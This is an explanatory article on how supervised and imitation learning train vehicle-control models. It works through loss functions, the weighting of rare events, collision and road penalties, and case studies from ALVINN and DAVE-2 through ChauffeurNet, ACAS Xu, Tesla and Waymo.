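# Loss functions and iterative error correction in supervised learning for vehicle control

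## How a supervised model comes to control a vehicle

In supervised learning, engineers fit a model to examples whose right answers they already have. For vehicles, the examples are mostly recordings of driving that pair camera images with what a competent driver did at that moment. A model that reproduces those answers closely enough can steer, brake or plan a path on its own. Researchers have built steering systems this way since the late 1980s, and cars on public roads now run software that grew out of the same idea. Training measures error on recordings, but safety depends on what the car does when there is no recording to follow. Much of the work in this field therefore concerns how far a small error on recordings supports a claim of safe driving.

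To collect training data for a model that keeps a car in its lane, a person might drive the car for an hour while a computer records the front camera's image and the steering wheel's angle ten times a second. Each pair of image and angle is a training example. The image is the input, and the angle is the label, meaning the answer the model should give. The model is a formula that takes in an image and returns a steering angle, and the adjustable numbers in the formula are its parameters. In a neural network, the usual choice for this job, most of the parameters are weights, which set how strongly each simple unit responds to each number it receives.

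In robotics, a policy is a model that maps what the vehicle observes to an action or a planned path. The expert is whoever supplies the correct answers, in this case the human driver, though it can also be a program. Behavior cloning means training a policy by supervised learning on the expert's recorded observations and actions. Training treats the expert's actions as correct, so if the driver cut every left-hand bend during that hour, the policy is trained to cut them too.

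### The training objective

An hour at ten examples a second gives 36,000 of them. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, writes the goal of behavior cloning as a search for the parameters that make the average loss over all recorded examples as small as possible:

$$\theta^{*} \approx \arg\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell\bigl(a_j,\, f(s_j,\theta)\bigr)$$

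Here $M$ is the number of examples. In example $j$, the car observed $s_j$ and the expert took action $a_j$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the model's parameters together, and $f(s_j,\theta)$ is the action the model outputs for $s_j$ with those parameters. The loss function $\ell$ turns the difference between the model's action and the expert's into one number, which is small when they agree. The sum divided by $M$ is the average loss, and "arg min" means the setting of $\theta$ at which that average is lowest, written $\theta^{*}$.

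Suppose that in three examples the driver steered 0, 2 and −1 degrees and the model outputs 0.5, 1 and −1. If $\ell$ is the size of the gap, the losses are 0.5, 1 and 0, and the average is 0.5 degrees. If adjusting a parameter raises the middle output to 1.6 and leaves the others unchanged, the average falls to 0.3 degrees. Training consists of many such adjustments, usually chosen by gradient descent, which changes the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

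A low average loss can still include dangerous errors, though. If the model matches the driver exactly in 35,990 of the 36,000 examples and is 30 degrees off in the other ten, the average loss is less than a hundredth of a degree, but any one of those ten errors might put the car in a ditch.

The training loss also covers only the situations in the recordings. Santana distinguishes the average loss over those recordings, which a computer can calculate, from the expected loss over everything the expert might have met, which the average only approximates. Nobody can compute the expected loss because nobody knows the distribution of those situations. Even the expected loss covers only the expert's driving, so it leaves out the situations that the policy would bring about by its own steering, where small mistakes can compound.

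### Three uses of "error correction"

People use "iterative error correction" for three different processes involving a car like this one, and confusing them leads people to think, wrongly, that the car learns from every wobble.

Training updates the model's parameters on a computer, usually away from the road. The training program compares the model's output with the label, calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss.

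A trained model corrects the car's steering on the road without changing its own parameters. If the car drifts 20 centimetres to the left, the lane line appears in a different place in the next image, and the model returns a slightly different angle, which brings the car back. Some designs add a further check on the model's output, also without any training. In *CARIL* (Delavari, Khalil and Kwon, 2025), the network outputs both a steering value and probabilities for 11 steering ranges from the same image. When one range has a probability of at least 0.9 and the steering value lies outside that range and its neighbours, the program replaces the value with the average of random draws from inside the range, which lands near its middle. In a driving simulator, the method reduced lane deviation and improved trajectory accuracy by up to 50% compared with the steering value alone.

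Retraining rounds are much slower. A person or program finds a fault in how the car drives, the developers assemble examples of better driving, and they train a new version. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes such a cycle for its robotaxis. A separate model, the Critic, flags poor driving in the logs of driverless trips. Waymo then generates better alternatives for those moments and uses them as training data. It tests the new version in simulation and releases it to the cars only after a safety review.

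The parameters normally stay fixed between releases, so a lane-keeping model that mishandled an image of a faded line on Monday will mishandle the same image on Tuesday. A car may still store facts as it drives, which can look like learning. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces the release notes for version 15 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system, which include an example. If the driver twice cancels the automatic slowdown at a speed camera, the car saves the location and no longer slows there. The owner can delete the saved location from a menu, and none of this requires changing the driving network.

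### Where the models sit in the vehicle

In the running example, a single network maps an image to steering. Many vehicles have instead used a chain of models, each of which can be trained separately with supervised learning. A recognition model finds lane lines, cars and pedestrians in the image, and its labels are often outlines that people have drawn. A prediction model estimates where other road users will be a few seconds later. Its labels take almost no manual work, because the rest of the recording shows where those road users went. A planning model uses the outputs of both to produce a path, with the expert's path as the label. A controller, often a hand-written formula, then turns the wheel to follow the planned path.

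Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the industry's early practice of using separate modules to detect pedestrians, track cars and notice that a light had turned green. Waymo says this became impossible to maintain at scale, and the company moved to fewer, larger models.

Developers disagree about how far to merge the stages of driving into one network. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa et al., 2016) argues for training a single network on the final steering error alone. Engineers choose intermediate goals such as lane detection partly because people can interpret them, but a good score on such a goal does not guarantee good driving. Waymo objects that when a network goes straight from pixels to steering, nobody can easily tell how it reached a decision. In Waymo's compromise, the training signal passes through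 the whole network, but the network also outputs objects and road layout explicitly, and a separate layer in the car checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. The two arguments barely conflict, because the paper's is stronger on how to reach a low driving error and Waymo's is stronger on how to check a particular decision.

Whatever the arrangement, developers can test the model in two ways. An open-loop test feeds it recorded images and compares its steering with the driver's. The model's outputs don't move the car, so the next image always results from the driver's steering, however bad the model's output was. In a closed-loop test, the model controls a real or simulated car. If it steers slightly left, it must then respond to the view from that position, and in a good simulator the surrounding traffic also reacts to the car.

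### ALVINN and DAVE-2

*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) described a neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network took in a 30-by-32-pixel video image and a coarse laser range image, and chose one of 45 steering directions. At first the labels came from a program rather than a driver. The program drew 1,200 artificial road scenes and calculated the correct turn for each. After 40 passes through these scenes, the network came within two steps of the correct direction on about 90% of new artificial images. It also steered the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second, in sunny autumn weather.

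The network failed on sharp curves when the artificial roads used for training had gentler bends than the test road. In a follow-up, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau therefore trained the network on real camera images taken while a person drove, with the person's steering as the label. He immediately saw two problems with this method, which is called behavior cloning. A good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings contain no examples of returning to it. A long straight stretch also fills the training set with nearly identical images, until the network steers straight regardless of the road's shape.

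To make up for the missing recoveries, he shifted every image sideways in software, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, and altered the steering label to match. He also kept a pool of 200 scenes to counter the repetition. The 15 versions of each new image replaced ten scenes on which the network already had the lowest error and five picked at random. Training took about five minutes, with the person driving at around 4 miles per hour. The network then drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's mechanical limit, for as much as half a mile, until the road ended or it reached a difficult intersection. The updates had stopped by then, and the computer only ran images through the finished network. The network was tiny, with 4,950 connections between its 960 inputs, 5 hidden units and 30 outputs.

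A later project called DAVE used a small radio-controlled car, which travelled about 20 metres between crashes in complex surroundings. Engineers at the chip maker NVIDIA had doubts when they took up the idea for public roads. According to *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), one of their first questions was whether video paired with human steering contains enough information to learn from.

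DAVE-2, which Bojarski and colleagues described in 2016, had fairly encouraging results on one narrow task, lane following. The network had about 250,000 parameters, and the team had collected about 72 hours of human driving by March 2016. The label was one divided by the turning radius, which passes smoothly through zero when the car goes straight. Like Pomerleau, the team added shifted and rotated views, with labels that would return the car to its proper position within two seconds. To train only on lane following, they discarded frames in which the driver changed lanes or turned.

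On a typical drive in New Jersey, DAVE-2 steered the car about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. It also drove ten miles of a divided highway without a human taking over. In simulator tests, the team counted each human intervention as six seconds of non-autonomous driving, and by that measure 98% autonomy still means twelve interventions an hour. DAVE-2 did show that steering labels alone can teach a network to detect the edges of a road without anyone marking them.

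### What deployed systems learn from recordings

Tesla is the clearest example of imitation at scale. Its *Article 39* page lists points on which FSD is incompatible with a United Nations rule on driver assistance. The first is the learning method, since FSD has at its core a neural network that learns to imitate high-quality, safe human driving. Tesla stopped using hand-written driving commands on highways in late September 2024, having made the same change for city driving earlier that year, according to Fortune (2025). In *The Future of Transport*, Tesla reports training on over 100 years of driving scenarios from its customers' cars, or roughly 12,000 times the hours used to train DAVE-2. The version 15 model that outputs driving actions has about 3 billion parameters, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v15's 'Reality View' has one complaint* (2026).

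Tesla no longer trains FSD by imitation alone. The notes for FSD version 14.3, as copied in Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026), mention an upgraded reinforcement learning stage. In reinforcement learning, the model tries actions and receives rewards or penalties for the results, so there is no recorded right answer to match. The same line appears in the August notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.21.5* (2026). It credits the upgrade with improvements in a wide variety of scenarios but does not describe the reward or include any measurements. For version 15, Tesla also trained the part of the network that processes images on millions of internet videos, and the company has begun to use the routes its fleet prefers to train navigation at the start and end of trips.

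Waymo, whose cars carry passengers without a driver, gives more detail. It used to rely heavily on recordings of careful human driving, but its driverless mileage now far exceeds that, so most of the available data shows its own software driving. Copying that driving unchanged would presumably copy its faults too, which may be why the retraining cycle replaces flagged moments with improved alternatives before training on them. Waymo also runs reinforcement learning in simulation and uses the Critic to evaluate the results. The resulting models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to reproduce their behavior, which is supervised learning with a larger model in place of the human expert.

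These are the companies' own descriptions, and outsiders have little means of repeating the training. NVIDIA released the parameters of its driving model Alpamayo 1, but not the training recipe or the 80,000 hours of recordings, according to KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026). KE:SAI published a much smaller research policy, with 68 million parameters, along with its code, data and failed experiments. Training it takes less than a day on a single machine with eight processors.

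## Choosing the loss function

Behavior cloning minimizes the average loss over many examples. Before training starts, developers choose the loss function $\ell$, the formula that scores each error. Their choice affects which errors remain after training. If two models are trained on the same recordings and differ only in their loss function, one may pass safely to the left of an obstacle while the other hits it.

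### Squared, absolute and Huber error

Let $e$ be the model's output minus the label, for example a steering error in degrees. When the output is a number, developers mostly choose among three losses:

$$\ell_{\text{squared}} = e^2, \qquad \ell_{\text{absolute}} = |e|, \qquad \ell_{\text{Huber}} = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}e^2 & \text{if } |e| \le \delta \\ \delta\left(|e| - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta\right) & \text{if } |e| > \delta \end{cases}$$

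The Huber loss equals half the squared error for errors up to a threshold $\delta$ and grows linearly beyond it. For errors of 0.1 and 3, half the squared error is 0.005 and 4.5, the Huber loss with a threshold of 1 is 0.005 and 2.5, and the absolute error is 0.1 and 3. The second error is 30 times the first, but its loss is 900 times as large under squared error, 500 times under Huber and 30 times under absolute error.

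Gradient descent changes the parameters in proportion to the slope of the loss. The slope of half the squared error is $e$, so one frame with an error of 30 degrees contributes as much to the update as 300 frames with an error of 0.1. This is a problem if the frame has a bad label, for example because the driver swerved around a pothole that the camera missed. Absolute error has a slope of the same size for every error, so the bad frame contributes no more than any other. But the slope doesn't shrink as the output nears the label, so the output can keep jumping from one side of it to the other. The Huber loss has a slope that shrinks near zero error and is limited for large errors.

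The Huber threshold matters only if errors exceed it. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, trained a small policy in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, using squared error for steering and the Huber loss with a threshold of 1 for throttle and brake. Throttle and brake run from 0 to 1, so an error can exceed 1 only when the model's output falls outside that range. The Huber loss was therefore almost always half the squared error, and its main effect was probably to give throttle and brake half the weight of steering.

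### When good drivers disagree

Suppose an obstacle stands in the road. In the recordings, 60% of drivers pass 2 metres to its left and 40% pass 2 metres to its right, and nothing in the image shows which way a driver will go. The model outputs one number $p$, its distance to the left of the obstacle's centre, so the drivers on the right are at −2. The average squared error is

$$0.6\,(p-2)^2 + 0.4\,(p+2)^2$$

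The average squared error has slope $2p - 0.8$ with respect to the prediction $p$, so it is lowest at $p = 0.4$. A model that predicts 0.4 hits the obstacle, although every driver in the recordings avoided it. Whenever the labels for the same situation disagree, the prediction with the lowest squared error is their mean, even if no driver did anything close to it.

For $p$ between the two groups, the average absolute error is $2 - 0.2p$, which falls until $p = 2$. Absolute error is therefore lowest on the path of the left-hand drivers, which is the median of the labels. The Huber loss with a threshold of 1 metre is lowest at 1.33 metres. If the obstacle is 1 metre wide and the car 1.8 metres, their centres must be at least 1.4 metres apart, so a car at 1.33 metres would clip the obstacle.

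Absolute error works here partly by luck. With a 50:50 split, every position between −2 and 2 has the same average absolute error, including 0, the middle of the obstacle. Absolute error can also fail when the output has more than one number. Suppose the obstacle is 15 metres ahead and the model predicts where the car will be in a few seconds. Of the drivers, 80% end up 20 metres ahead, half of them 2 metres to the left and half 2 metres to the right. The other 20% go straight and stop after 10 metres. The median sideways position is 0 and the median forward position is 20, so a model trained with absolute error on each coordinate would drive straight into the obstacle.

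### Losses that keep several options

One way out is to have the model output a probability for each option. The usual loss is then cross-entropy,

$$\ell = -\log q_y$$

where $q_y$ is the probability that the model gave to what the driver actually did. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. If the model gives "left" a probability of $q$, its average loss at the obstacle is $-0.6\log q - 0.4\log(1-q)$, which is lowest at $q = 0.6$. The model keeps both options in their true proportions. Something must still choose between them, and it must hold to the choice. A program that drew a side at random for each new image could change its mind several times on the way to the obstacle.

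Developers divide the range of steering angles into bins and treat each bin as a class, which limits precision. Cross-entropy also ignores the distance between bins, so when the right answer is "straight ahead", it penalizes a model as much for choosing the next bin as for choosing full lock.

Delavari and colleagues trained a network to output both a steering value and the probabilities of 11 bins. They gave equal weight to squared error on the steering value and cross-entropy on the bin probabilities. On test images, the most probable bin was correct 76% of the time. The network recognized 92% of the straight-ahead cases, but only about a third of the cases in the two neighboring bins. Those two bins cover the gentlest turns according to the paper's bin boundaries, although the paper describes them as sharp turns, so many of these mistakes were probably small in degrees.

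Correcting the steering value by the bins helped mostly on the route with two turns, where the average maximum deviation from the reference path fell from 26.0 to 8.9. It fell only from 7.1 to 6.7 on the route with one turn and from 1.56 to 1.50 on the straight road. There were ten runs per route, and the uncorrected two-turn runs had a standard deviation of 36, so a few very bad runs probably account for much of the gain. The tests covered only steering, since the car never braked.

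A mixture model avoids bins by describing each option as a bell curve with its own centre:

$$\ell = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(y;\, \mu_k, \sigma_k^2)$$

Here $y$ is the driver's position or path, $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of the bell curve at $y$, and the model outputs the probability $\pi_k$, centre $\mu_k$ and spread $\sigma_k$ of each of $K$ options. At the obstacle, the lowest average loss for a single bell curve is 2.09, with its centre at 0.4 and a spread of 1.96 metres. Two curves centred on 2 and −2, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and spreads of 0.2 metres, reduce it to −0.02. The loss can be negative because a narrow bell curve can be higher than 1. Developers usually set a minimum spread, since otherwise the loss can fall without limit as a curve narrows onto a label.

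Many recent planners don't list the options at all. They turn random noise into a path, and different noise can lead to different paths. In a diffusion planner, the training program mixes noise into a recorded path and trains the network to recover the noise:

$$\ell = \left\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_k, k, c) \right\rVert^2, \qquad x_k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\; x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\; \epsilon$$

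The recorded path is $x$, the scene is $c$, the noise is $\epsilon$, and the network's estimate of the noise is $\epsilon_\theta$. As the noise level $k$ rises, $\bar\alpha_k$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. To plan a path, a program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the estimated noise.

Flow matching uses a straight line between the noise $z$ and the recorded path $x$. Wang, Taş and colleagues (2025), in *FlowDrive*, train their planner on this loss, with an optional weight that depends on $t$:

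$$\ell = \left\lVert v_\theta(t, x_t, c) - (x - z) \right\rVert^2, \qquad x_t = (1-t)\,z + t\,x$$

At a random point $t$ between 0 and 1 along the line, the network predicts the velocity that leads from the noise to the path. Planning starts from new noise and follows the predicted velocities from $t=0$ to $t=1$ in a few steps.

Both losses are squared errors, but they don't produce the 0.4-metre average because the network averages over velocities at a given $x_t$, and $x_t$ already contains much information about which side the driver was on. If the position is 1.2 at $t = 0.5$, either the driver was at 2 and the noise was 0.4, or the driver was at −2 and the noise was 4.4. With standard normal noise, the second case is about 22,000 times less likely. The best prediction is therefore a velocity of almost exactly 1.6, which takes the position from 1.2 to 2 in the remaining half unit of time.

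With too few steps, the planner outputs the average again. At $t=0$ the position $z$ is pure noise and carries no information about which side of the obstacle to pass on, so the best velocity is $0.4 - z$. A planner that takes a single step adds this to $z$ and arrives at 0.4, inside the obstacle, whatever the noise was.

### Rare events

All these losses are averages over recordings, and most recordings show uneventful driving. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 frames require braking at 8 m/s² and the rest require none. A model that never brakes but is otherwise perfect has a mean squared error of $10 \times 64 / 10{,}000 = 0.064$. Squared error ranks it above a model that brakes when needed but is off by 0.3 m/s² in every frame, which has an error of 0.09.

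Losses that resist bad labels make this worse. Under absolute error, the model that never brakes scores 0.008 and the other model scores 0.3, almost 40 times as much. The formula treats an emergency stop like a faulty label because both are rare and far from the prediction.

Real recordings are about this unbalanced. Wang and colleagues report that a million scenarios sampled from nuPlan, a public collection of driving recordings, may include only one lane change with a vehicle ahead, compared with some 350,000 scenarios of a car standing still. Kieto set a quota for each type of turn when collecting simulator runs, but 89% of the five-frame training examples still showed straight driving and only 2% showed any braking. Most of a 30-second run with a turn is spent driving to and from the junction.

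The simplest remedy is to multiply the loss on rare cases by a weight. In the braking example, a weight of 1.41 on the ten frames is enough to reverse the ranking under squared error. Under absolute error, a weight of 39 is needed.

Sai Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *RedLight-VLA*, calculate the weights from the expert's own future path. An example receives extra weight if the expert braked harder than 3 m/s² at any moment, braked harder than 1.5 m/s² for half a second, or lost more than 30% of the initial speed. Similar rules pick out hard acceleration and starts from rest, because a model can learn to stop well and then fail to move off again. Within each group the largest weight applies, the two groups' weights multiply, and 15 is the maximum. The training program then rescales the weights so that they average 1:

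$$\bar w_i = w_i \cdot \frac{N}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j}$$

If nine ordinary examples have weight 1 and one braking example has weight 11, the average weight is 2, and dividing by it gives weights of 0.5 and 5.5. Without this rescaling, larger weights would increase the whole loss and make every parameter update larger, as a higher learning rate would.

The tests compared the model's planned paths with recorded ones, without using the plans to drive a car. Combining the weights with a second change, extra outputs trained to report the traffic light and the stop line, modestly reduced the share of plans that overshot the stop line at a red light, from 7.3% to 6.8%. The share that stopped needlessly at a green light rose from 3.2% to 3.9%. The extra outputs alone raised needless stops to 4.0%, so the weights don't seem to have caused the increase. The combination also had smaller path errors than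 either change alone.

Instead of changing the loss, developers can show the model rare examples more often, which has much the same effect on average. Wang and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. One made each example's chance of selection inversely proportional to how common its nuPlan scenario label was. The other sorted the experts' paths into 20 clusters by shape and used how common each cluster was instead. Their final planner used the clusters. Because these are computed from the paths themselves, the method depends less on a label that may apply to only one example in a million.

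*Mining the Long Tail* (2025) compares ways of favouring critical examples in offline reinforcement learning, a related kind of training in which a policy learns from fixed recordings and a reward. In closed-loop simulation, every method led to far fewer collisions and departures from the road than uniform sampling did. Weighting single moments worked better than weighting whole scenarios for quick reactions and comfort, but worse for reaching the goal.

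Weights can't add information that the image lacks. Suppose drivers brake one time in ten when they see a pedestrian standing near the kerb. With a weight of 10 on braking, a model trained with cross-entropy will give braking a probability of $10 \times 0.1 / (10 \times 0.1 + 0.9)$, or 53%, and will brake for most such pedestrians. The developers may want that, but the 53% no longer estimates how often drivers brake. Weighting a handful of examples also raises the risk that the model memorizes them.

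### Errors that cost more in one direction

If a car underestimates its braking distance it may hit something, and if it overestimates the distance it merely brakes early. A loss can reflect this by charging more for errors on the dangerous side. Let $y$ be the true distance and $p$ the prediction, and suppose that underestimates cost nine times as much:

$$\ell = \begin{cases} 9\,(y-p) & \text{if } p < y \\ p-y & \text{if } p \ge y \end{cases}$$

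Suppose the loss is nine units per metre when the prediction is too low and one unit per metre when it is too high. Raising the prediction slightly then reduces the loss for each stop it underestimates by nine times as much as it increases the loss for each other stop. The two effects balance when the prediction is too low in one case out of ten, so the best prediction is the 90th percentile. For ten stops of 31, 32 and so on up to 40 metres, predicting the mean of 35.5 metres gives a total loss of 125, while any prediction between 39 and 40 metres gives 45. Statisticians call this a quantile loss. One stop in ten is still longer than predicted, and estimating a higher percentile well requires many more recordings of long stops.

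Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, used an asymmetric loss to train a neural network to preserve the decisions of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu relied on a table of scores for five advisories: no conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. It issued the advisory with the highest score. The table covered 120 million combinations of the two aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. At more than 2 gigabytes, it was too large for certified aircraft computers, so they trained the network to reproduce its scores.

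Networks trained with squared error reproduced the scores well but often changed which advisory scored best. For example, suppose the best advisory scores 10.0 and the runner-up 9.8. Outputs of 9.85 and 9.95 give the aircraft the wrong advisory with a squared error of only 0.0225 each, while outputs of 10.3 and 9.5 give it the right one with a squared error of 0.09 each, four times as large. Cross-entropy on the best advisory would have corrected the choice but would not have preserved the scores, which the system needs because it averages them over several possible states when sensor readings are uncertain.

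The researchers therefore kept squared error and multiplied it in the harmful direction. With $e$ as the network's score minus the table's, and $c$ as a constant factor:

$$\ell = \begin{cases} 4c\,e^2 & \text{best advisory, score too low} \\ c\,e^2 & \text{any other advisory, score too high} \\ e^2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The factor of 4 compensates for there being four other advisories for each best one. The network reproduced 90–94% of the table's turning advisories with the asymmetric loss, compared with 72–74% with ordinary squared error. Over all states, the network trained with the asymmetric loss disagreed with the table 2% of the time and took up 2.4 megabytes. The main alternative, decision trees of up to 100 megabytes, disagreed more than 6% of the time.

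The first network took 50 times as long to run as the table, so the team replaced it with 45 small ones, each for a different part of the table. In 10 million simulated encounters, the small networks had a near-collision rate of 1.85 per 10,000, compared with 1.47 for an updated version of the table. The rate was higher partly because a small network could not reproduce a sudden jump in the table's scores, so the team moved that part of the calculation out of the network.

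The asymmetric loss also made ACAS Xu harder to tune. Designers tune the system by adding costs to the scores afterwards, for example to stop a strong turn from ending too soon. The loss had pushed the best score up and the others down, so these costs were often too small to change the advisory. The solution was to work out the best advisory with the costs included and use that in the loss. The near-collision rate then fell to 1.45, and the share of encounters in which the system reversed a turn fell from 4.4% to 3.1%, still above the table's 2.7%. If each simulated encounter counts equally, the rates amount to 1,451 near-collisions for the networks and 1,472 for the table, a difference too small to show that the networks are safer. But they matched the table's safety in about a thousandth of the space.

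### Penalties for collisions and leaving the road

The aircraft table contained a score for every advisory in every state, but a driving recording shows only what the expert did. Experts rarely crash, so the recordings used with an imitation loss contain few or no examples of the crashes that training most needs to prevent. Developers can add terms to the loss that penalize dangerous plans directly.

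Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, did this at Waymo with a network that received a top-down drawing of the road, the traffic lights, the intended route and the other road users, shown as boxes. The network output ten future positions, 0.2 seconds apart. They trained it on about 26 million examples, or some 60 days of driving.

Its imitation losses combine several of the formulas above. For the position at each step, the network gives a probability to every 20-centimetre square of the drawing, and the loss is cross-entropy. Absolute error then applies to a finer adjustment of the position, and to the heading and speed. The network also outputs $B_k(x,y)$, the probability that the car's body will cover the point $(x,y)$ at step $k$, and most of the added losses use it. On a drawing of $W$ by $H$ points,

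$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{collision}} = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y} B_k(x,y)\, Obj_k(x,y), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{road}} = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y} B_k(x,y)\,\bigl(1 - Road(x,y)\bigr)$$

where $Obj_k$ is 1 at points that another road user occupies and $Road$ is 1 on the road. A point where the network puts its own car with probability 0.8, and where a parked car stands, adds 0.8 to the first sum. A third penalty has the form of the second, with a car-wide strip along the expert's path in place of the road, so it penalizes leaving the path but not a different speed. Two further losses train the network to predict other road users' movements and the shape of the road.

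On ordinary recordings the collision penalty soon drops to almost nothing, because a network that imitates safe drivers rarely predicts an overlap. Bansal and colleagues therefore created harder examples by moving the middle of a recorded path by up to half a metre, turning the car there by up to 60 degrees, and fitting a smooth path back to the original end point. Some of these paths hit other cars or left the road. When a path hits a car, the imitation loss falls as the network comes closer to reproducing the crash, while the collision penalty rises. To resolve this conflict, they tried either halving the weight of the imitation losses or switching those losses off for a random half of the examples, which they called imitation dropout.

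They compared five versions in a closed-loop simulator, in 20 variations of each of three situations:

| Version | Parked car: passed / hit / stuck | Off-centre on a curve: recovered | Slow car ahead: slowed / hit / stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 20 / 50 / 30% | 0% | 75 / 0 / 25% |
| + altered paths | 55 / 45 / 0% | 50% | 95 / 5 / 0% |
| + penalties | 40 / 60 / 0% | 50% | 95 / 5 / 0% |
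| + penalties, imitation at half weight | 55 / 45 / 0% | 100% | 100 / 0 / 0% |
| + penalties, imitation dropout | 90 / 10 / 0% | 100% | 85 / 5 / 10% |

The altered paths brought the first large improvement, before the researchers added any penalties. Adding the penalties while keeping the imitation losses at full weight brought no gain, and the car passed the parked car in three fewer of the 20 runs, which may be chance. The penalties seem to have helped only once the researchers weakened the imitation losses. Even then, the best version had a new fault in two runs, where it tried to pass the slow car and scraped the left edge of the road.

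All five versions were also trained with the car's own past positions hidden in half of the examples. A network that always receives these positions can predict braking from the braking already under way, and it will then never start to brake for a stop sign on its own.

On 10,000 ordinary recorded examples, the imitation-only version had a smaller position error than the version with dropout, although it drove much worse. The penalties had improved the model's driving but made it match the recordings less closely. Bansal and colleagues also ran the final version on a real car, where it handled stop signs and turns, but they published videos of those drives without counts of successes or failures.

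No version in that comparison had penalties without altered paths. Fernandez Pinto and Gilles (2022), in *Enhanced Behavioral Cloning with Environmental Losses for Self-Driving Vehicles*, tested that combination with penalties that begin before any contact. They add two terms to the squared error:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{squared}} + K_1\,\ell_{\text{social}} + K_2\,\ell_{\text{road}}$$

The social loss is a bell-shaped penalty over each road user, as long and wide as the user's bounding box, evaluated along the planned path. The road loss is $\exp(-d^2/k)$ on the road and $\log(d+1)$ off it, where $d$ is the distance to the kerb and $k$ is chosen so that the on-road loss falls by 90% within a metre of the kerb.

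On recordings from Boston and Singapore, the two terms together reduced the planned car's average overlap with other road users from 0.520 to 0.479 square metres, and with off-road areas from 1.861 to 1.440. The squared error also fell slightly, from 1.069 to 1.040. So penalties can help on ordinary recordings, at least by open-loop measures.

### How a penalty can go wrong

A penalty changes the model's behavior wherever its formula differs from what the developers meant, and the road loss above shows how easily that happens. The printed formula gives a penalty of 0.98 ten centimetres inside the kerb but only 0.10 ten centimetres outside it, and the penalty doesn't reach 1 until the car is 1.7 metres off the road. Mounting the kerb would therefore reduce the loss. The slopes on both sides still lead back towards the road, which may be why training worked. The paper describes a penalty that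 keeps rising beyond the kerb, so the code may differ from the printed formula.

The social loss does not account for the movement of other road users. It uses a map of their current positions, so a path that follows a moving car is penalized for reaching the car's current position two seconds from now, even though the car will probably have moved on. This probably explains why the human drivers' paths had an overlap of 0.478 square metres with other road users. Fernandez Pinto and Gilles identify using timing in the losses as a promising improvement.

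A heavy collision penalty can also make the model too cautious, because the easiest way to reduce the penalty is to stop. Suppose the expert drives past a row of parked cars at 10 m/s, the imitation loss is $(10-v)^2$ for a planned speed $v$, and the expected collision penalty is $\lambda v$. The total loss is lowest at $v = 10 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 4$ the car drives at 8 m/s, and with $\lambda = 20$ it stops.

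There is some evidence of the milder effect. As Fernandez Pinto and Gilles raised the weight of the social loss from 0 to 10, the overlap with other road users fell below that of the human drivers, and the squared error began to rise. They suggest the model was keeping a greater distance than people do. Evidence of outright stopping is harder to find. In the ChauffeurNet comparison, the car got stuck most often with no penalties, and the version that used penalties best, if anything, passed too readily. Developers can guard against the problem by keeping the imitation loss in the total loss and counting unnecessary stops, as Sai Sudhakar and colleagues did at green lights.

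### Plans that no car could follow

Many planners output a path as a series of points, and their losses compare each point with the expert's position at that time. For example, an expert drives straight ahead, and two plans each have a point every half second. In one plan, every point is 0.3 metres to the left of the expert's position. In the other, the points alternate between 0.3 metres to the left and 0.3 metres to the right. Both plans have a squared sideways error of 0.09 m² at every point. The first is a good drive slightly off-centre, but the second requires sideways accelerations of 4.8 m/s², about half the acceleration due to gravity, reversing every half second.

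In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) checked the plans of several published policies against limits on acceleration, turning and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). For VaVAM, a flow-matching policy, 44% of the points in its planned paths broke at least one limit, compared with 16% for UniAD, an older policy that predicts a single path. Most violations were in the middle of the path. The researchers point out that losses usually apply the same scale to all points, so the far points dominate training because errors grow with distance.

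A small position error also did not indicate a good plan. In simulation, VaVAM's plans were a median of 1.2 metres from the human path in drives that ended in a collision, and 2.0 metres from it in drives that VaVAM completed.

Zhang and colleagues left the training loss alone and repaired each plan before the car followed it. Their method keeps the plan's last point and the car's own recent positions fixed, and moves the points in between to minimize

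$$3\,S + 8\,C + 0.05\,D, \qquad S = \sum_i \left\lVert p_{i+2} - 2p_{i+1} + p_i \right\rVert^2 + \dots$$

The smoothness term $S$ is large when the path changes speed or direction abruptly. The dots stand for the same calculation on the car's heading. $C$ penalizes sharp turns, and $D$ penalizes moving far from the original plan. The calculation takes about 20 milliseconds.

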